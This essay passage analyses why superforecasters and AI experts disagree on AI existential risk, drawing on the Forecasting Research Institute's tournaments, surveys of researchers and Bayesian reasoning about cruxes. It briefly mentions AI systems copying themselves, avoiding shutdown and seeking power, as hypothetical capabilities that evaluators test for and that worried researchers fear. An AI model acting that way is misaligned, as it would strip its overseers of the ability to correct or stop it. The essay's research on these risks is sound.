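The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The worried group had 11 domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

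The Forecasting Research Institute defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than many people would: either extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A large and prosperous population permanently ruled by AI would not count. One reader, who otherwise shared the worried group's views, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. A broader definition might therefore have raised some estimates considerably.

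The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited something outside the debate, the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. If each group had given the other's original median as much weight as its own, both would have ended near 13% using a simple average, or near 2% using the geometric mean of the odds.

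Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates by roughly 5%, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

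It is hard for any crux to do much better, because the answer may move both people in the same direction. Suppose a worried forecaster at 25% thinks there is a 60% chance of such a finding. She would move to 30% if it came and 17.5% if it didn't. A sceptic at 1% gives the finding a 20% chance, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap between them is now 24 points. It would grow to 27 after the finding and shrink to 17 without it. An onlooker who thinks the finding 40% likely would expect a gap of

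0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points.

The expected gap shrinks only because the two forecasters disagree about how likely the finding is. If they and the onlooker had all given it a 40% chance, each forecaster's expected later estimate would equal her present one. The expected gap would then stay at 24 points however much the answer moved them, provided the worried forecaster's estimate stayed above the sceptic's either way. So people who agree on the chance of a near-term finding can't expect the answer to bring their estimates of distant risks closer together.

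The two sides agreed on many forecasts. In the tournament, the participants who were most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 short-range indicators. In the collaboration, the two sides also agreed on some long-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant an 88% chance, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

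The worried group expected AI to far exceed human abilities sooner than the sceptics did, and thought AI systems would more commonly develop goals that could lead to extinction. The sceptics doubted that even an advanced AI would find it easy to kill everyone, and had more faith in society's response. The institute found more general differences behind these. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

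The two sides therefore wanted different evidence. The sceptics' best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, while the worried group's mostly concerned progress in alignment research. Neither side put much weight on AI's near-term economic effects or on many of the usual measures of its abilities. Both expected to learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but the institute thinks it more likely that people would take a peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information.

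The two groups may disagree less about policy than about probability. Many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity.

The institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, so it is unsurprising that they were hard to persuade. Scholars in other fields have also found that working with an opponent seldom leads people to adopt the opponent's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants in such projects were asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. By that standard, the participants in the AI collaboration were rather stubborn, but not extraordinarily so.

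### Which side forecast the near future better

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares with the forecasts. The table gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| What the questions measured | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
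| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. For each of the four results, the ratio between the two columns gives a likelihood ratio of between about 2 and 4 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. The results are far from independent, because anyone who underestimates language models in general will probably be wrong about all four. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the combined evidence, which could be little stronger than a single result.

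That still counts in the experts' favour, but it concerns how fast AI improves. The 2023 exercise showed that two people can both expect powerful AI this century and still differ by a factor of more than a hundred on the probability that it will end in catastrophe.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters on the AI questions too, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

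Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

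The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A person who always predicts no change would correctly predict no extinction in any year without one, so success on such questions provides very little evidence about the size of the risk.

So far, participants' short-range accuracy has not shown whose long-range estimates to trust, although the institute had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The study could have missed a modest relationship, since only a few of the 38 questions concerned AI and the participants did not differ much in skill. But the results don't support the claim that better forecasters are either more or less worried.

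More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.1 to 1.

### What wider surveys add

The two debates involved fewer than 200 people, many of whom had thought about existential risk for years. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses.

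The answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could control, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. People in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. But the clusters did not divide people neatly. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

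Many participants knew little about the arguments they were judging. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would use some of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% of participants had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and a third said the same about the alignment problem. The least worried participants were the least familiar with these ideas.

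Field concludes that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That may help, but the correlation between knowing these concepts and worrying about AI doesn't show that learning them makes people worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some then take jobs in it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, and they knew less than the other respondents about some standard machine learning topics.

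Survey results also depend on wording. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts of researchers who had published machine-learning papers, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 5%. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so the higher median looks like the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found in professional forecasters. But different people answered the two questions, and many chose round numbers, so a fairly small difference between the groups could have moved the median from 5% to 10%.

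Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a format designed to bring people's views closer together. Over three rounds, experts answered anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revised their own answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, and the repeated rounds can remove disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

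The study defined catastrophe broadly enough to include a worldwide collapse of democracy as well as deaths and financial losses, so two experts who gave the same risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been imagining quite different events. Saeri and colleagues warn that their averages describe what the panel believed and are not calibrated frequencies. It is also easy to lose track of whose estimate is being cited. The study's introduction attributes a 3% estimate of extinction from AI to "forecasters" in the 2022 tournament, but 3% was the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

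### Why so few people moved

If people disagree because each side has *different evidence*, they should converge once they share it. Field's survey gives this explanation some support, since many AI researchers have never come across the main arguments for concern. The explanation fits the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration much less well. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the sceptics' median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Some evidence may be hard to share. Someone who has spent years training AI systems, or watching confident predictions fail, may not be able to convey what she has learned in a comment thread. But if unshared evidence were the main cause of the disagreement, the two sides' forecasts for the next few years would probably differ more than they do.

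*Different starting assumptions* fit the results better. Different ideas about how fast the world changes could explain why forecasters and experts agreed about 2030 but disagreed about 2100, why they understood each other without changing their forecasts much, and why they disagreed about nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI.

Different starting probabilities can't fully explain the disagreement, however. By Bayes' rule, two people who agree on the strength of an argument should multiply their odds by the same factor, however far apart they began. In the collaboration, the sceptics' median odds rose by a factor of 1.2, while the worried group's fell by a quarter. These are small changes in the medians of small groups, and outside events explain some of them, so they are weak evidence by themselves. But the participants also said that they gave different weight to theoretical arguments,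 so they seem to differ in their standards of evidence as well as their initial probabilities. Standards of evidence are harder to change by argument, because people use them to judge the argument.

The remaining explanation is *weak incentives to change*. A forecaster may soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast of next year's inflation, but she doesn't expect that to happen with a forecast for 2100. A bonus for persuading others also gives her no reason to let them persuade her. Karger and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. They say the stalemate would be puzzling among ideal Bayesians, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the risk of being proved wrong is more distant. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts only for the long range.

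An honest person who thinks AI will be manageable until it far surpasses people, and disastrous afterwards, would show the same pattern, with ordinary forecasts for 2024 and an unusual one for 2100. Worried participants also overestimated other people's AI forecasts, which fits biased thinking somewhat better, but they may have just assumed that others shared their views. Weak incentives would also affect sceptics, who face just as little risk of embarrassment in 2100 for keeping a very low forecast.

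The data suggest that the people in these two exercises disagreed mainly because they started from different assumptions, including different standards of evidence. Weak feedback probably helps the disagreement last. Among AI researchers more widely, unfamiliarity with the arguments may matter much more.

Experiments could better separate the last two explanations. Researchers could pay some participants for their reciprocal scores on long-range questions and give others a flat fee. If weak incentives are the main obstacle, the first group should work harder to understand its opponents and end up closer to them. People might learn to predict their opponents' answers without believing them, so the researchers would also have to ask what each person thinks. They could also run the same kind of debate on a subject where people's general outlooks differ just as much but the answer will be known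 within a year. If the two sides stayed apart even when they knew they would soon be scored, incentives could not be the main reason. The institute has asked whether a different topic would produce similar results.
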